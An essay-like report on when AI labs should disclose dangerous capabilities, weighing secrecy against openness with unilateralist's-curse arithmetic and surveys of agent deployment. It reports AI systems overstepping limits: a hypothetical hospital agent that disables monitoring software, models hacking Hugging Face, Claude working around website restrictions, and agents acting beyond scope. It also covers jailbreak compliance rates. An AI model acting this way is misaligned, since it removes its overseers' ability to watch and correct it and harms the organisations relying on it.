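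Developers normally send California summaries of internal risks every three months, so a capability could appear, and even leak, between two summaries. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for only 42 days before announcing it. The definition of an incident is narrow. A model that escapes its controls counts if someone is injured or dies. Otherwise, it generally counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's accident in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face, might not have qualified.

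### China and the Paris Call

China restricts some AI disclosures too. In 2020 it began requiring government approval to export several AI technologies, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This was guidance rather than a published law, much like the American requests of 2026.

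Chinese officials also require companies to disclose information to the government. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The two-day rule gives another ministry early knowledge of software flaws. Chinese laboratories still release model weights for anyone to download, and the government seems to accept this even though it worries about what researchers might say at conferences abroad.

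No agreement yet commits the United States and China to tell each other about dangerous capabilities. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, is one of several modest first steps. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

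## Early deployers who do not know the safety problems

An early deployer is one of the first organisations or people to put a new capability to real use. Early deployers usually mean no harm, but they may not know how the capability fails, or may not believe the warnings. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to describe a new model's risks, but nobody has to read the description before using the model.

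Suppose the laboratory with the mail-server model sells it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and a hospital lets the agent repair its servers. The model sometimes switches off monitoring software that gets in its way. The hospital could run into this problem for several reasons:

- The laboratory saw it in testing and never told the hospital.
- The laboratory gave a warning, but the hospital's managers thought the tests were unrealistic.
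- The managers believed the warning and went ahead anyway, because a competing hospital was saving money with the same agent.
- Nobody had found the problem yet, because it appears only on networks as old and complicated as the hospital's.

With more disclosure, the laboratory would report the safety problems it knows about, and good evidence might persuade managers who doubt them. Disclosure would do little about competition between hospitals, and it would not help with problems that nobody has found.

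### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Some people conclude from this worry that researchers should keep quiet about how they give models new abilities. Publishing a method lets more groups build such a model, and some of them will be less careful than the laboratory that published it. In a 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that even if 90% of the groups trying to build human-level AI are very careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy powerful models. They conclude that indiscriminate publishing favours careless groups.

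The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, adopted an unusually strict nondisclosure policy. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

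MIRI's researchers were looking for basic concepts for understanding AI and could not predict what those concepts would lead to. Interval arithmetic, which tracks possible errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A new theory of safe AI could turn out like either one, and MIRI thought it might take years to tell which.

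Careless deployers were at most implicit in this reasoning. MIRI also wanted its researchers to think more freely. They had reported that their brainstorming at closed retreats ranged more widely because they didn't have to check each idea for dangers before sharing it with a colleague. The institute also thought its early results were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with safety researchers elsewhere.

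Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it published safety research but generally did not publish research on making AI better at tasks in general, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

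Anthropic has since released some of the most capable models in the world. Competitors can see what is possible by using these models, even though they can't read how Anthropic built them. Withholding the methods therefore no longer hides what can be achieved, but it still slows down groups that couldn't work out the methods themselves.

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, drew the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on sharing information* (2023). He wanted researchers to share tests of what language models can do, the results, and descriptions of the models' strengths and weaknesses. His recommendation included small improvements to agents when they were hard to separate from the test results, but not methods for training more powerful models.

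The main reason for sharing capability research was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A developer might guard the weights too loosely, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond mostly to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

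That guess depends on how much time the world loses when AI speeds up. Christiano thought that work on agents now would use up easy improvements that others would otherwise make later. Speeding up AI by one day now might therefore slow it by half a day later on, when safety researchers would have better models to study and each day would be worth about twice as much. The loss and the gain would then cancel out. If the later slowdown were only a fifth of a day, the net loss would be 0.6 of a day. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the net loss from zero to 0.9 of a day.

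In a reply to the post, Oliver Habryka said that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he doubted that agents would stay easy to check. Christiano expected people to build agents out of steps that humans could read and understand, but Habryka expected developers to train models on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make the models' reasoning harder to follow. Developers have since relied heavily on such training, so the argument that better agents make AI safer looks weaker than it did in 2023. Another reader noted that people can reject that argument and still accept that better knowledge of capabilities helps people prepare.

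### The unilateralist's curse

Both arguments have to deal with the fact that many groups decide separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several groups can act alone and affect everyone. They assume that each group wants what is best for all, but that each makes mistakes in estimating the consequences. If the action is harmful, each of N groups has a chance p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

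1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 65%. The most optimistic group therefore determines whether a release happens, even if most groups judge the risk correctly.

The unilateralist's curse is most severe for publication, because once one group has published a training method, the others achieve little by keeping it secret. With deployment, the other groups' restraint often still limits the harm. If one of ten hospitals gives an unreliable agent control of its servers, patients at the other nine, more careful hospitals remain safe. Those patients would also be at risk if a single failure could spread, for example if the agent began attacking other networks.

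The curse also works in reverse when any one of several people can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose a useful safety warning needs approval from ten managers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous to publish. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Companies that require several approvals for each paper, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, may therefore suppress warnings as well as dangerous methods.

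The 65% figure assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. Groups that read the same system card, run the same tests or build on the same model will often make the same mistakes. Each of the ten groups in the table still has a 10% chance of misjudging the release, but some of that chance may come from a blind spot they all share.

| Source of the errors | At least one group releases | All ten release |
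|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mistakes | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 45% | 5% |
| Entirely from a shared blind spot | 10% | 10% |

When groups share the same errors, it is less likely that any of them releases something unsafe, but much more likely that all of them do. This is better for publication, where a single release causes most of the harm, but it may be worse for deployment, because no careful group is left to show that the others have made a mistake.

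Groups also influence each other. A company that sees a competitor release a model may decide that the model must be safe, or that it must not wait. This can raise the risk above what the formula gives for independent groups. A company may also judge the danger correctly and release anyway because it profits, a case the formula doesn't cover.

### Asking before acting

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Groups can share their reasoning before anyone acts, hold a majority vote, or follow existing laws and customs. A group that can't consult the others can require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Each group should then act only if it estimates the benefit at 0.54 or more when there are two groups, or at 1 or more when there are four.

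Consulting others about dangerous research is difficult because a laboratory may have to reveal a finding to ask whether it should be revealed. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because if one country bans a release and another allows it, the more optimistic government decides for both.

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, surveyed 47 people before funding research to measure what language models could do. All 47 had worked full-time for years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra expected the research to speed up AI somewhat but thought the benefits were greater. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports that 30 people replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of the 47 would still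 have been in favour.

The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier, but weaker evidence that the project was wise. The respondents belonged to a fairly small community and read each other's work, so they may have shared some mistakes. Cotra tried to limit this by including people from different schools of thought. One of them, Nate Soares of MIRI, was undecided. Soares thought tests might give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding if a test found something dangerous.

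*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies to Bostrom and colleagues that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. It also argues that most people are already too reluctant to defy the group, and that a rule of conformity would make this worse. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that the historical record might not favour their rule, though they suspected that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

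The history supports some kinds of disclosure more than others. Semmelweis was spreading a safety finding, and a colleague who followed his advice needlessly would have lost only a few minutes washing their hands. The harm from mistakenly publishing a dangerous training method is not limited in this way. The essay also accepts that people should be especially careful about sharing weapons technology, though it argues that the dangers of that technology are already widely understood.

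### More deployers or better-informed ones

The main argument for silence is that publishing a method lets more groups deploy the capability. The main argument for openness is that each group is less likely to misjudge the capability if its safety problems are published, provided people believe what they read.

Suppose three laboratories can build a risky kind of agent, and each has a 10% chance of deploying it unsafely. Publishing the method would let 30 groups build it. Publishing the known safety problems would cut each group's chance of doing so unsafely to 2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each group's mistakes as independent.

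| What the laboratories publish | Groups able to deploy | Chance that each makes the mistake | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| The method | 30 | 10% | 96% |
| The method and the safety problems | 30 | 2% | 45% |
| The safety problems | 3 | 2% | 6% |

Publishing the method with good warnings is much better than publishing it without them, but still worse than publishing nothing. The warnings would have to cut each group's chance of a mistake to about 1% to make up for the 27 extra groups. This is evidence against the view that openness is safe as long as a paper has a thorough section on risks.

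If the other 27 groups would soon discover, steal or distil the method anyway, keeping everything secret only postpones the 96% risk. The laboratories would then do better to publish the safety problems as early as possible, so that the newcomers have read the warnings by the time they can build the agent. Doubts that secrecy can last are a strong reason to share safety findings but a much weaker reason to share methods, because publishing the methods early would still let the 27 groups build the agent sooner.

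### What deployers know and disclose

Little public information exists about the safety of the AI agents that organisations already use. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, mostly in public documents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries related to safety (56%), compared with about 8% of all other entries.

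According to the AI Agent Index website, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and 23 agents had no third-party testing on record. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nine of the 30 came with capability scores, often without matching safety information.

These figures measure what companies publish rather than what they know. A large customer may get test results privately. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 23% responded, so some of the gaps may come from poor documentation.

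Even a careful buyer may lack information about the agent itself. Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, to which the company selling the agent adds tools, permissions and instructions. The model's system card can't cover every such combination, so a hospital might have hundreds of pages about the model and nothing about the agent it bought. Business customers also tend to watch an agent closely during setup and supervise it much less once it is running.

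Surveys suggest that many organisations have already noticed problems:

- A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.
- Seventy percent of organisations let agents act without human approval, but only 49% can audit everything the agents do, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*.
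- In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% said their controls needed to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).
- The security company Trellix surveyed 600 heads of security and found insider risks from AI agents at 95% of companies. Detecting and responding to them took an average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

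If Zorz's two figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% of them let agents act without approval and can't fully audit what the agents did. Some of these organisations could have an accident and never learn the cause, so they couldn't disclose it.

"Beyond intended scope" can mean anything from opening the wrong file to deleting a database, and companies that sell security products benefit from alarming numbers. Still, the answers indicate that most of these organisations know their controls are weak and use the agents anyway, so they are not deployers who have never heard of the dangers. This weakens the case for openness, because telling people what they already know won't make them more careful.

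Security teams seem to be more cautious. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security firm Flashpoint, which found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI and that many worried about the harm agents could do. People with professional knowledge of a danger may be more willing to act on it. But their caution also leaves defenders without tools that attackers are free to use.

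Anyone who deploys an open-weight model takes over much of the work of keeping it safe. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Developers have since replaced these models, and an American agency has an interest in how American products compare with Chinese ones. But a company that had switched to the cheaper model expecting similar safeguards would have been wrong.

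Developers differ in their safety practices too. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had experts grade seven developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control. The grades are partly subjective, but they offer little support for dividing developers into a few who have solved the safety problems and many who haven't.

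### Surprises at careful companies

The argument for silence is strongest if the silent developer understands its model better than newcomers would. In 2026 even developers with large safety teams failed to anticipate what their models would do, as OpenAI did when its models hacked Hugging Face. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

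A laboratory is usually the first to use its own model for real work, so it is an early deployer too. Some failures appear only when a model has access to real tools and a real network, and the staff then learn about them from an accident.

Despite these surprises, careful developers still differ from careless ones. Anthropic investigated what had happened, changed its procedures and told the public, while an organisation that can't audit its agents might have noticed nothing. For that reason, nobody should treat a developer's silence as a sign that it has the problems under control.

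The October report is also a good example of a disclosure that is mostly about safety, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a better model. Another company that gives its agents internet access can learn from the report that its agents may work around restrictions, and can then add checks or cut off their access.

### Publishing safety findings and withholding methods

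Publishing the safety problems and keeping the methods secret had the lowest risk in the invented example. In practice, much research belongs to both categories. Anthropic's 2023 statement included a separate category, "alignment capabilities", for new ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The technique made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Safety researchers have long argued about whether it was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, partly because later safety techniques were built on it.

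Testing has the same difficulty. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to help it do its best by giving it good instructions and useful tools, which may then help others get more out of the model. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* acknowledges that publishing its methods in full could make it easier to develop harmful capabilities. When ARC Evals, part of Christiano's organisation, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

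Publishing test scores can also encourage competition. A reader of Christiano's post worried that laboratories would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, to prove that they had the most capable model. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without saying which model achieved it. Governments would still learn what AI can do, and companies couldn't use the results to advertise their models. But anonymous results would be little help to a hospital that is choosing between two agents and needs to know how each one behaves.

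One possible rule is to publish a result if it advances safety more, relative to capabilities, than the average piece of AI research. An average result brings both safety and danger closer, so only a better-than-average one improves the balance. But nobody can measure this ratio, and MIRI's example of probability theory shows how long the effect on capabilities can take to appear. The rule also sets a low bar for a safety group, because if nearly all its other results are far better than average, publishing one that is barely above average lowers its overall ratio of safety to capabilities progress.

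A more practical test is whether a finding is more useful to somebody who already has the model or to somebody trying to build one. A hospital needs to know when the agent fails, what the early signs are and which settings make failure less likely, but not how the laboratory trained the model. Training techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback do badly on this test, even if they improve safety, because they are mainly useful to developers. The laboratory might share these techniques with other developers that have good security, since they would make those developers' models safer too.

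Someone has to apply such a test to each paper. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards drawn from a company's own safety and security teams, and private repositories that record the date of each unpublished discovery. These records could protect researchers' credit, as Szilard and Breit tried to do for physicists. The reviewers would know the research well, but they would work for a company that may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure. Outside reviewers could reduce this conflict of interest, though each added person with a veto makes it more likely that somebody blocks a useful warning.

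Some safety findings also help attackers, even when they reveal nothing about training. A hospital can use a description of a jailbreak to protect its systems, but a criminal can use it to attack them. Who should receive the details depends on how the developer released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can fix the safeguards first, warn its customers privately and publish the details later, much as software makers do. A developer that released the weights openly doesn't know who has downloaded them and can't repair the copies, so it can reach those users only by telling everyone, including the people who will use the jailbreak.
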